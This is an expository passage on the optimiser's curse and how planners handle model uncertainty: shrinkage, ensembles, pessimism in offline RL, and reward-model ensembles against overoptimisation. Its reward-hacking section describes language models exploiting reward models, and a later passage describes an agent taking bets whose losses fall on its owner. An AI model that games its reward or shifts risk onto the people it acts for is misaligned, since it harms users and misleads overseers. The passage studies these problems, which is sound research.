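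Both variances are 1 here, so the planner halves every estimate. It predicts 1.09 for the winner, which is what it gets on average. The correction works for any number of plans because the posterior mean is the average true value over all the cases in which the planner would see the same data. The planner's choice depends only on those data, so choosing a plan gives it no further reason to lower that plan's estimate. A planner that also subtracted one posterior standard deviation, 0.71, would value the winner at 0.38 and choose a guaranteed 0.5 instead.

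This correction can look like pessimism when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 1.0 with an error variance of 0.25, and an unfamiliar plan has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 4. Their posterior means are 0.8 and 0.3, so the neutral planner picks the familiar plan. If the estimates were −1.0 and −1.5 instead, the posterior means would be −0.8 and −0.3, and the neutral planner would pick the unfamiliar plan. A pessimist would apply the larger penalty to the unfamiliar plan in both cases.

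### When the posterior is wrong

The correction depends on knowing how much the true values vary. Suppose the planner still assumes a standard deviation of 1, but the true figure is 0.5. The best of ten estimates now averages 1.72. The planner halves it to 0.86, but the plan is worth only 0.34 on average. The planner picks the right plan of the ten, because halving every estimate doesn't change their order, but it would wrongly turn down a guaranteed 0.6 for that plan.

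Online companies have the same problem when they test many changes to a website and use the same data to pick the best ones and estimate how well they work. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates are arguably especially sensitive to the prior here. In simulations reported in a 2026 paper with the same title, the Bayesian estimate stayed accurate however noisy the data were, as long as the prior was right. When the true effects were larger than the prior assumed, the estimate became less accurate because it shrank real effects too much. A bad prior can therefore make a planner too cautious as well as too bold.

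An ensemble may not shrink its estimates at all. If each member fits a resample of the data as well as it can, the members' estimates scatter around the original one. When the original is 2.18, the ensemble mean is also about 2.18, although the plan is worth 1.09. Subtracting about one standard deviation of the error would bring the estimate close to the truth. Here the penalty makes up for a missing prior, so justifying it requires no special dislike of ignorance. But the right penalty depends on how many plans the planner compares, and with 1,000 plans it would have to be more than twice as large.

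A penalty for disagreement does nothing about errors that all the models share. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how such errors arise when people use a model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefit. They found 55 papers from the past decade of the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two relied on a model in this way. The papers that defended the practice did so on four grounds:

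- The model is accurate on new data, stable when retrained, and well calibrated.
- The historical data come from random assignment.
- The type of model is flexible enough to include the truth.
- Separate data went into choosing the policy and evaluating it.

Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which all four conditions hold and the false gain can still be arbitrarily large. The cause is regularisation, which keeps a flexible model from fitting noise by pulling its estimates towards a default value, most strongly where data are scarce.

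This could happen when a government assigns refugees to cities. Suppose one group has a 20 percent chance of finding work in every city, and the average for all refugees is 40 percent. Many of the group have gone to city A, so the model correctly predicts 20 percent there. Few have gone to city B, so regularisation pulls the prediction for B towards 40 percent. Sending the whole group to B then seems to nearly double its employment, but the actual rate would stay at 20 percent. The model is still accurate on the historical data because so few of the group went to B, and retraining it produces the same error.

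Bastani and colleagues tested the problem in a more realistic simulation of refugee matching, built so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The model-based method still estimated employment gains of about 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent reported in published studies of refugee matching. This doesn't show that the published gains were false, and Bastani and colleagues note that the teams that reported them have since confirmed gains without relying on a model.

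One such method uses only the past cases in which the historical decision matches the new policy's, and gives more weight to matches that were unlikely. It requires knowing how likely each historical decision was, and its results can be very noisy when there are many possible decisions. But it doesn't have to predict the outcomes of decisions that weren't made, so the optimiser has no wrong predictions to exploit.

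### Driving on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues compared averaging with pessimism in a driving simulator. They trained agents on an autopilot's driving in one simulated town, then tested them on roads with features that the town lacked. Each agent made ten attempts at each of 27 routes. An attempt succeeded only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard errors:

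| Rule | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 47 ± 15 |
| Best case | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 ± 21 |
| Average | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 65 ± 23 |
| Worst case | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 63 ± 5 |

The worst-case rule did better than the average on abnormal turns and at roundabouts, and worse on hills and in the busy town. All four differences are small compared with their standard errors. Over all 27 routes, the success rate was about 70 percent for the average and about 69 percent for the worst case, compared with 53 percent for the single model and 51 percent for the best case. The worst-case rule led to fewer infractions per kilometre than the average everywhere except on hills, but those differences are also within the margin of error.

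The study gives good reason to use several models and to avoid optimism on unfamiliar roads, but it doesn't show that pessimism beats averaging. As in the nuScenes tests, the "average" was the mean of the log-likelihoods, which is itself mildly cautious.

Searching less is another possible defence against overoptimisation. Filos and colleagues also tried a planner that chose from 64 stored trajectories instead of adjusting a trajectory freely. It ran about 20 times faster and did equally well on familiar roads, but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. The stored trajectories came from the training town, so they may not have included a suitable one for a new kind of road.

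### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of records, such as logs from earlier robots, and can't try actions while it learns. This makes overoptimisation a particular danger, because the program can't correct an overestimate of an action's value by testing the action. It also uses its value estimate for one state to calculate the values of the states that lead there, so a single error can spread to many other estimates.

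Conservative offline methods deal with this by penalising actions that the data don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) describes how these methods developed. Two early examples, MOReL and MOPO (both 2020), use ensembles of models. If the models disagree about an action by more than a set amount, MOReL treats the action as leading to a dead end with a large penalty. MOPO subtracts a milder penalty from each predicted reward and limits simulated runs to a few steps, so the model's errors have little time to build up. RAMBO (2022) instead trains the model to predict low values for the policy while still fitting the data.

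These methods became standard because they worked better than the alternatives of the time. MOPO outperformed MBPO, a similar method without the penalty. On the D4RL benchmark, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On 12 of its datasets, all of simulated walking and running robots, MOPO averages 70.3 and RAMBO 68.9. Later conservative methods have overtaken both, and VIPO, the best in Ni and colleagues' comparison, averages 83.6.

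But the early comparisons did not test the neutral view. The learners without a penalty looked for the best policy as if the data left no uncertainty about the world, which Ni and colleagues regard as optimistic. This optimism works if the data cover enough possibilities. In 2020, researchers trained ordinary learning methods on 50 million recorded steps of Atari games and got better policies than the one that had produced the records. A year later, MuZero Unplugged also did well without pessimism, in tests that included 200 million Atari steps. With smaller or narrower datasets, optimism usually fails.

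### NEUBAY

Ni and colleagues tested the neutral view with NEUBAY ("neutral Bayesian"), a program they first released in December 2025. It maximises the average return over an ensemble of models, with no penalty for disagreement between them. Its policy uses the full history of a run to identify which model is right and adjust. This is an approximate form of Bayes-adaptive planning.

They introduce the idea with a choice between two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the data come from it. The ensemble's uncertainty about the second is about ten times greater. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a cautious agent that plays 100 times will always use the first machine. The neutral agent tries the second for a while and then keeps whichever seems better. In their tests, the neutral agent did slightly worse than the cautious one when the second machine was worse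 than the first, and much better when the second machine was better.

Suppose the second machine pays out either 20 or 80 percent of the time. The agent plays it ten times, then switches back to the first machine unless the second has paid out at least six times. Compared with always playing the first machine, this strategy loses about 3 payouts on average if the second machine is bad and gains about 29 if it is good. The second machine is therefore worth trying if it has more than about a 10 percent chance of being good.

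Scaling this up to robots is harder because the models' errors accumulate during a simulated run. The usual response is to keep runs short, but Ni and colleagues found that short runs made overestimation much worse once they had removed the penalty. As with the implicit value ensemble, each run's estimate is the sum of the predicted rewards and the value function's discounted estimate of what follows, which is the part most prone to overestimation. With a discount of 0.99, the value function's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. Estimates from long runs therefore depend mainly on predicted rewards, which is an improvement if the model predicts them well.

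NEUBAY ends a simulated run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the training data. Most of its runs could therefore last for dozens or hundreds of steps. It also uses one model throughout each run, as averaging over plan values requires, whereas many earlier methods switch models at every step. It uses layer normalisation, a standard technique, to limit how far the predicted state can move in one step and so stop errors from exploding.

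So NEUBAY doesn't rely fully on its posterior either. Disagreement between the models determines how long the program uses their predictions, though it doesn't lower a plan's score. NEUBAY also mixes real data into its training, and Ni and colleagues describe a large share of real data as soft regularisation. Its results support planning without a penalty when these precautions are in place.

The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best rival on four sets of tasks. For the last two sets, the rival is the best one that also learns a model.

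| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, finding a way through mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY scored below the best rival on every group of datasets, though only slightly on the first. But it achieved the highest average score yet on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. On one Adroit dataset, it raised the best score from 74.1 to 91.3.

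To test pessimism separately from the rest of the design, Ni and colleagues added penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY itself. These are the average scores, leaving out Adroit and AntMaze tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero:

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
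| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average across D4RL, small penalties made little difference and large ones hurt performance. This is the most direct evidence against general pessimism, but the comparison is biased towards the version without a penalty, because Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings for each dataset with the penalty at zero and kept those settings when they added it. They also tuned by testing policies in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a true offline learner. Without those tests, an overconfident policy would be harder to spot.

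The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On records from a moderately skilled one-legged hopping robot, adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. On random data from the same robot, a penalty raised it from 24.5 to 48.2. The two tasks needed penalties of different sizes. So some pessimism can help a great deal, but a designer may not know when to use it or how much without testing in the real world.

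Other changes to NEUBAY show how much the neutral approach depends on the quality of the models. When Ni and colleagues reduced the ensemble from 100 members to 5, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 65.9. When they instead ended simulated runs at a stricter limit on disagreement, which 10 percent of the training data exceeded, the average fell to 22.5 because the program severely overestimated its values. Averaging over models was not enough to control overoptimisation without the long simulated runs.

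AntMaze remains the clearest failure. The simulated robot rarely gets a reward, and its frequent contact with the ground makes its movements hard to predict. Adding a penalty made the results worse, so a lack of caution doesn't seem to be the main problem. But LEQ, a method that does use pessimism, scored more than twice as high as NEUBAY. The way a method applies pessimism evidently matters as well as the amount.

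### Ensembles of reward models

The same problem occurs on a large scale in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The possible responses are like plans, and the reward model estimates their values. If the language model gets too good at earning high scores, its responses can become worse by human standards. Researchers usually call this reward hacking.

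In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared averaging with pessimism in a simulation. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and they trained ensembles of five much smaller models on its preferences. In some tests they flipped 25 percent of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. A language model then produced up to 12,500 responses to each question, and the ensemble picked the best.

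With the flipped preferences, choosing responses by the ensemble's mean score led to overoptimisation. As the number of responses grew, the large model's score for the chosen response eventually fell. Choosing by the lowest score in the ensemble, or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance, avoided this. Still, all three rules improved the final result by up to about 75 percent over a single small model, so much of the benefit came from using several models.

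When Coste and colleagues used the ensemble to train the language model, not only to choose among its responses, the cautious rules did not fully prevent overoptimisation. To prevent it, they also needed a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour, measured by relative entropy. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough with the cautious rules, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

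Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less favourable view of pessimism. When they chose among up to 64 responses, ranking by the reward models' average score usually worked best or close to it, and ranking by the minimum was worse overall. Cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on a task of summarising online posts. How the reward models were trained mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. With the largest models they compared, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original language model's 85.3 percent of the time on the summarising task. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3 percent if they shared the same initial training, and to 90 percent if each had its own.

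An invented example helps explain why the two studies could disagree. Suppose the planner has a safe response worth 1, and each new candidate is worth 3 or 0. Five reward models score each candidate as a 3 or a 0, and each model is wrong 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. The planner accepts a candidate if its combined score is above 1.

| Candidate | Accepted by the average | Accepted by the worst case |
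|---|---|---|
| Really worth 3 | 97 percent | 17 percent |
| Really worth 0 | 47 percent | 0.2 percent |

A planner that uses the average accepts nearly all the good candidates but also about half of the bad ones. One that uses the worst case avoids the bad candidates but also rejects most of the good ones. Which is better depends on how many of each there are. If half the candidates are good, a neutral planner that knows the error rates will accept any candidate that at least three models score as a 3. If only one in a hundred is good, it will accept only those that all five models score as a 3. It then makes the same choices as the worst-case rule, although it has no aversion to ignorance. The plain average does badly here because it ignores how rare good candidates are.

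A planner that picks the top response out of thousands is in a similar position. Excellent responses are rare, so a very high score is more likely to be a mistake. Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues searched up to 64, which may partly explain why caution helped more in the first study. The simulated preferences and flipped labels may also have contributed.

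Neither rule helps when all the reward models make the same mistake. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, about 8 percent of the responses people had preferred were lists, but training against an ensemble raised the share of lists to about half. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. When the reward models scored factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less useful. The individual reward models shared these tendencies, so even the lowest score would have been too high.

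Recent theory supports this account. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the reward models' errors are independent and average out to zero, training on the models' mean approaches the result of training on the true reward as models are added. The remaining gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models roughly halves it. If the models share a bias, the result approaches that of training on the biased reward, however many models there are. The paper also shows that the harm from a given error can grow exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original behaviour weakens.

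Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the exponential rule for reward models in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. The variance penalty is exact if the posterior over a response's reward is normal. They suggest using the average when the language model must stay close to its original behaviour, and the worst case when the reward model could be wrong in any direction. But their Bayesian derivation gives an optimistic version of the formula, while assuming an adversary gives the pessimistic one, so a designer cannot choose between them from the mathematics alone.

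They also point out two weaknesses of the variance penalty. With five reward models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 percent of the true variance. The penalty can also push a score below the lowest score any model gives. Suppose eight of ten models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.64, so a penalty of five times the variance gives a score of −2.6. The matching exponential rule gives −0.84, just above the lowest model score.

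Researchers still use worst-case estimates in training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), for instance, scores each response by the lowest of several reward estimates from an ensemble of language models. This makes sense if at least one of the estimates is likely to be low when a response is bad.

### Coverage, posterior quality and the chance to adapt

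How well the data cover the possible actions and how good the recorded behaviour was seem to matter most in offline learning. Ni and colleagues grouped their 33 datasets by both. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 with mediocre behaviour but moderate coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with mediocre behaviour and narrow coverage.

This pattern makes sense. If the recorded behaviour is poor, staying close to it gives up a lot of possible improvement. If the behaviour is reasonably good but the records show little variety, staying close gives up less, and the models' predictions about everything else are guesses. Pessimism then avoids relying on those guesses without giving up much. With very broad data, the models' predictions differ little, so the choice of rule matters less.

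In the remaining cases, whether averaging can be trusted depends on the quality of the posterior. Averaging works well if the models' errors are small and independent, or if a good prior corrects for them. A penalty for disagreement can help when some models avoid an error that others make. If they all make the same error, a designer needs different models or new data. NEUBAY's large ensemble and Eisenstein and colleagues' separately trained reward models both improved results without changing how ignorance was treated.

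Being able to adapt also matters. When Ni and colleagues removed NEUBAY's memory, so that it could no longer learn during a run, its AntMaze average fell from 43.2 to 1.3 and its D4RL average from 80.1 to 75.8, though its NeoRL average rose slightly, from 64.7 to 66.8. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

A planner can also adapt by asking for help. Filos and colleagues looked at 50 simulated crashes for each method and found that disagreement between their models four seconds before a crash was a useful warning, while a single model's likelihood was not. They then built a version that hands control to an expert when the disagreement passes a threshold and learns from what the expert does. On the tasks where the original agents had done worst, its success rate rose as it received more demonstrations. This method uses disagreement to decide when to get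 more information, but it leaves open how to score a plan when nobody is available to help.

A designer can check whether a planner needs more caution by comparing the values it predicts for its chosen plans with the actual results. If the results are usually lower, the planner is subject to the optimiser's curse and should shrink its estimates or penalise the plans it has least information about. If they match on average, the planner doesn't overestimate overall, though it may still overestimate some kinds of plan and underestimate others. The check needs real results or an evaluation that doesn't rely on the same model. Otherwise the errors that led the planner to choose a plan will also make the plan look successful.

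## What each rule says about the designer's preferences

Choosing a knowledge equivalent also fixes how much average performance a designer will give up when models disagree. Every setting implies such a tradeoff, though a designer who asks for a "robust" planner may not have considered it. The table gives the tradeoff for six rules.

| Rule | Trade the designer accepts | Parts of the posterior that count | Setting to choose |
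|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A point under one model for a point under any equally likely model | All, by weight | None, once the scale of value is fixed |
| Worst case | Any amount of average value for a higher lowest value | Only the worst model, whatever its weight | Which models to include |
| CVaR | Any gain under the better models for any gain under the worst | The worst fraction, by weight | The fraction α |
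| Mean minus deviation | κ points of average for one point less of standard deviation | All, though high values can count against a plan | κ |
| Exponential, averse | More than one point where the plan does well for one point where it does badly | All, but low values most | a |
| Mean plus bonus | β points of average for one point more of standard deviation | All, though low values can count in a plan's favour | β |

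Suppose the designer can improve plan B by one point under a single model. With averaging, the plan's score rises by 0.5 if that model is model 1, 0.3 if it is model 2 and 0.2 if it is model 3. With the exponential rule and a coefficient of about 0.009, the score rises by 0.38, 0.27 and 0.35, so a point under model 3 counts for nearly as much as a point under model 1, although model 1 is two and a half times as likely. With a bonus of one standard deviation, an extra point under model 3 lowers the score by 0.19, which few designers would knowingly accept.

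### Eliciting a setting

People find it easier to compare plans than to choose coefficients. A designer who knows B's values under the three models, and trusts the posterior, can say what sure value they would exchange for B. A price list helps them find this value by offering a choice between B and a sure 30, then between B and a sure 35, and so on. The point where the designer switches to the sure value is their knowledge equivalent for B.

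Economists measure attitudes to known odds with similar lists. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes one by Charles Holt and Susan Laury with ten pairs of lotteries. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery in the first four pairs and the riskier one in the other six. Between 56 and 81 percent of the participants were risk-averse, depending on the stakes.

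Suppose the designer switches at 60. This rules out averaging, which gives 66, and the worst case, which gives 0. It leaves at least three rules, each with a different setting, and other plans can show which of them fits:

| Rule | Setting that values B at 60 | Value of C | Value of B with every payoff ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a of about 0.009 | 55.8 | 176 |
| Mean minus deviation | κ of about 0.18 | 54.0 | 600 |
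| CVaR | Worst 80 percent | 47.5 | 600 |

If the designer would exchange C for about 56, the exponential coefficient passes the check. An answer near 47 would suggest CVaR, which at this setting does not count the 100 that C yields under model 3. The first two rules give similar values for C but very different values for the enlarged plan. A designer who would want 600 for the enlarged plan cannot use a coefficient of 0.009 at both scales.

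None of these answers shows that the designer minds ignorance. To test for that, the designer should also value a lottery with known odds that yields 90 with probability 0.5, 70 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If they value it at 60 too, they dislike variable payoffs whatever the cause, and the utilities should reflect that. If they value it at 64, ignorance accounts for only 4 of the 6 points between 60 and the lottery's mean of 66.

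Answers can also depend on how someone asks. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, asking about each amount 50 times. They then changed details that should make no difference. For Claude Opus 5, reversing the order of the options moved the certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all the amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. For three other recent models, no such change moved it by more than 0.19.

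People also answer inconsistently, and small inconsistencies can change the planner's choice. If the designer's answers for B range from 57 to 63, the exponential coefficient could be anywhere from about 0.005 to 0.013. The planner picks B at the lower end of that range and A at the upper end.

### Three reasons for departing from the average

A designer might value B at 60 because they dislike depending on a guess about the model, or because they don't trust the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Another designer might value an uncertain plan above its average because the planner would learn from trying it. The right setting depends on the reason, and so does how it should change as data arrive.

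Someone with a real preference about ignorance should keep the same coefficient throughout. The penalty shrinks by itself as the models come to agree. If B's values move halfway towards their mean, the penalty at a coefficient of 0.009 falls from 6 points to about 1.4.

A designer who distrusts the posterior needs a setting that depends on how good the posterior is. If a small ensemble might give rough weights, the designer can relax the setting after training more members and finding that the weights hardly change. If the true model might be missing, more data can be a reason for greater caution. Suppose repeated runs of B yield about 45, with some noise. No model predicted this, but model 2's prediction of 70 is the closest, so the posterior may settle on model 2. There would then be no disagreement to penalise, so a fixed preference about ignorance would not stop the planner from valuing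 B at 70 and choosing it over a plan that reliably yields 60.

A bonus that represents the value of learning should fall to zero by the last decision, or sooner if the planner has already learned everything useful.

A designer with several of these reasons shouldn't merge them into one number. If a penalty for ignorance and a bonus for learning cancel in the first round, their combined setting is zero. In the last round the bonus should be gone and the penalty should remain, but a planner using the combined setting would apply neither. Also, no one can tell from a single number, such as the β of Filos and colleagues, why the designer chose it.

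### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives a model of distrust that responds to evidence. The decision maker has a list of models and updates the weights by Bayes's rule, but worries that none of the models is right. The value of a plan is

K(π) = Σₘ p(m) min over q of { expected payoff under q + (1/λ) × relative entropy of q from m }

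For each model m, an imagined adversary may replace the model's predictions with any other probabilities q, but incurs a penalty for the change, as in the exponential rule. The decision maker then takes an ordinary average over the models. They are therefore neutral toward uncertainty about which model on the list is best, and are cautious only because they doubt the list itself.

The number λ measures this doubt. To set it, the decision maker divides the probability of the data under the best model in a much wider set by its probability under the best model on the list. They then take the logarithm of this ratio and divide it by the number of observations times a constant c. If the list contains the true model, the logarithm stays small as data accumulate, so λ tends to zero and the decision maker ends up simply averaging. If every model on the list is wrong, the logarithm keeps growing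 with the data and λ settles at a positive value.

In one of Lanzani's examples, a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The decision maker can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The decision maker considers only two models, one with a 90 percent chance of heads and one with a 40 percent chance. The second fits better, so a planner that averages over the models comes to believe it and bets on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 per toss but loses 0.2 on average, while staying out would have given it 0.

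The logarithm for this coin grows by about 0.081 per toss. With c at 0.1, λ settles at about 0.81, a bet on tails is worth −0.19, and the decision maker stays out. With c at 1, λ is only 0.081, the bet still looks worth 0.16, and the losses continue. The decision switches at c = 0.2. The designer therefore still has to choose c under Lanzani's rule, and no single c works for every decision.

Lanzani does show that dividing by the number of observations is the right way to adjust caution in one important respect. With a suitable c, the decision maker's long-run average payoff is at least close to what they could have guaranteed, and close to the best possible if the list of models is nearly right. In some problems, no rule that reacts consistently more or less strongly to poor fit achieves both. Dividing by the square root of the number of observations, for instance, makes the decision maker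 react too strongly to small early failures, and leads to worst-case behaviour when the models are wrong. A rule that reacts too weakly to poor fit leads back to betting on tails.

The proof requires that the same model fits best whatever the decision maker does. This excludes choices between untried slot machines, where results from one machine may reveal little about the others. Learning matters most in such choices. Caution may also rise and fall in cycles. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models fit the results of a conservative policy well. As its doubts about the models fade, the bank tries a more aggressive policy. The models fit those results badly, so its doubts return and it goes back to the conservative policy.

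### Attitudes that agents learn in training

Designers can also train an attitude into an agent instead of writing down a formula. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, did this with choices between two urns of ten marbles. They trained an ensemble of 20 agents on urns with red, white and green marbles, which gave rewards of −1, 0 and 1 respectively. They then trained a top-level policy that received only the mean and standard deviation of the ensemble's values for each urn. Its training included blue marbles, which were absent from the ensemble's training, and the experimenters chose the reward for these.

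The test used yellow marbles, which were new to both parts of the system. One urn held only white marbles, so it always paid 0. The more yellow marbles the other urn held, the more the ensemble disagreed about it. As the number of yellow marbles rose, agents that had lost a point for each blue marble chose the all-white urn more often, and agents that had gained from blue marbles chose it less often. The pattern was similar when the agents had to learn what the urns held by drawing from them 20 times.

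Grau-Moya and colleagues also tried the method in a grid world where agents collected marbles. Across 200 starting layouts, agents that had gained from blue marbles picked up more of the unfamiliar grey ones, and agents that had lost from blue marbles picked up fewer. The cautious agents also collected slightly fewer of the good green marbles, because avoiding red and grey ones made some green ones harder to reach.

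Grau-Moya and colleagues call the two kinds of agent ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-seeking, but the experiment can't distinguish a preference about ambiguity from a belief about how it will turn out. The top-level policy maximised its average reward in training, where the ensemble's disagreement was a sign that marbles would give low or high rewards. A neutral planner that expected unfamiliar marbles to lose it a point would also avoid them. The method seems best suited to a designer who has examples of how unfamiliar situations tend to turn out. If the examples are unrepresentative, the agent will be cautious or bold in the wrong situations.

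Language models also acquire attitudes to known odds, perhaps without anyone having chosen them. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that some models have stable attitudes across navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. In the tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, the certainty equivalent of a gamble worth 10 tokens on average rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more averse, and Opus 5.5 more averse still, with very high rates of refusal. A designer who uses such a model to choose plans should first measure its attitude to known odds, and test its attitude to unknown odds separately, because these gambles all had stated odds.

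### Whose attitude should count

The designer who exchanges B for 60 may not be the person who uses the plan or the person it harms. The three reasons for departing from the average help show who should decide. The people who built and tested the models are usually best placed to judge how far to trust the posterior, but a preference about ignorance should come from the people who have to live with the outcome.

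The person who benefits from learning may not be the one who bears the loss. Suppose two patients face the choice between plans A and C, one after the other. Trying C on the first patient loses them 2 points on average, and 20 if model 1 is true. The second patient gains 8 on average. A planner that maximises the total will try C, but the first patient has reason to object.

Clatterbuck and colleagues set out three views on how an AI agent should take risks for a user: it could adopt the user's attitude to risk, follow some required standard, or use any reasonable attitude, including its developer's. They suggest that the choice depends partly on whether people value their attitude to risk for its own sake. A cautious saver's adviser might secretly gamble the savings and win slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. The saver has lost nothing if caution is only a way to get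 money, but the adviser has wronged them if they also care about not taking such gambles. An agent that writes emails and arranges meetings in a user's name should probably copy the user's attitude, while one that works more like a tool need not.

The designer often doesn't know what the user wants. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people deciding for someone else in this situation should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. For example, a carpool driver needs the passengers' permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to make them late by repairing the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution also harms people, such as an investor who misses gains they would have risked money for. If some users would accept 55 in exchange for B and others would need 66, a designer following Buchak's principle would give everyone A, and the second group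 would lose 6 points on average.

Letting each user choose a setting avoids this loss but may put other people at risk, as when a driver picks a bold setting that also endangers pedestrians. Thoma discusses a related difficulty in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, where each driver may choose a selfish setting even though all would prefer everyone to choose a considerate one.

Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whose choices the agent is making. If a self-driving car acts for its owner, it may be as risk-averse as a reasonable owner. If it acts for a manufacturer or regulator responsible for thousands of cars, it should be risk-neutral in each choice, because good and bad luck will almost certainly even out.

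Thoma considers only cases where the agent knows the probabilities, and the second half of the argument doesn't apply when the agent doesn't know them. Luck evens out over thousands of users, but errors about the model don't, because the same model is true for every user. A regulator may still choose to be neutral, but can't justify it by saying the errors will cancel out.

An agent can also take too much risk because it doesn't bear the whole loss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) considers agents that stop when their budget runs out, while their owner remains liable for any further loss. Suppose such an agent has 10 points left and can take an even bet that wins 20 or loses 100. The agent can lose only 10, so its expected gain is 5, but the owner's expected loss is 40. A larger penalty for losing doesn't help if the agent still counts only the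 first 10 points. The designer has to make the agent count the owner's whole loss.

The problem is harder when the people affected believe different models. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who wants to take a weighted average of these models but fears that all of them are somewhat wrong. The planner must also follow any clear unanimous preference between policies whose outcomes everyone values in the same way. Mudekereza proves that such a planner uses one person's belief and ignores the rest. If one person puts the chance of harm at 20 percent and another at 60, the planner uses one of these figures and never an average such as 40. The planner regards a blend of two models as a statistical artefact that is less informative than either model.

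Blending becomes possible again under stricter conditions. People must differ in their tastes, some of them must have at least one belief in common, and each person's set of plausible beliefs must be a regular region around a central model. The planner then uses a weighted average of the central models, giving more weight to people with smaller regions, who are more confident. A designer may not want this either, since confident people can be wrong. In both cases, wanting robustness doesn't determine whose model counts, and it can even lead the planner to use one person's model for everybody.

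### A value judgement inside an estimate

Building any attitude to uncertainty into a planner can disguise a value judgement as an estimate. Suppose a planner reports that B is worth 60. Most readers will take this as a forecast, but the models predict 66 on average, and the planner has subtracted 6 because its designer was cautious. A neutral user who trusts the 60 would choose a sure 63 over B and lose 3 points on average because of a preference they don't share. A user who subtracts their own safety margin from the 60 will count the same doubt twice.

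Averaging still requires the judgement, because a planner has to choose between A and B. If it picks B, someone gets 6 points more on average but has a one-in-five chance of getting nothing, and may object as strongly as the neutral user did. The designer can at least show the judgement by reporting B's value under each model, the weights, the average of 66, and the 6 points subtracted, with the reason for subtracting them. Anyone with a different attitude can then change the number of points subtracted.

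Investment firms already do something similar. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's comparison of three model portfolios from 1970 to 2014. The conservative one returned 8.1 percent a year with a maximum loss of 14 percent, and the aggressive one returned 10 percent a year with a maximum loss of 44.4 percent. The broker offers only portfolios it considers reasonable, but customers can see how much return they would have given up by choosing a more cautious one.

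The objection is harder to answer when training has built the attitude into the planner's values. In the agents of Grau-Moya and colleagues, for example, the top-level policy's values already reflect the rewards from blue marbles, so nobody can recover the average by removing a known penalty or bonus. As with a world model biased towards good outcomes, the designer would need a separate estimate of the average before a user could judge how much the attitude reduces reward.
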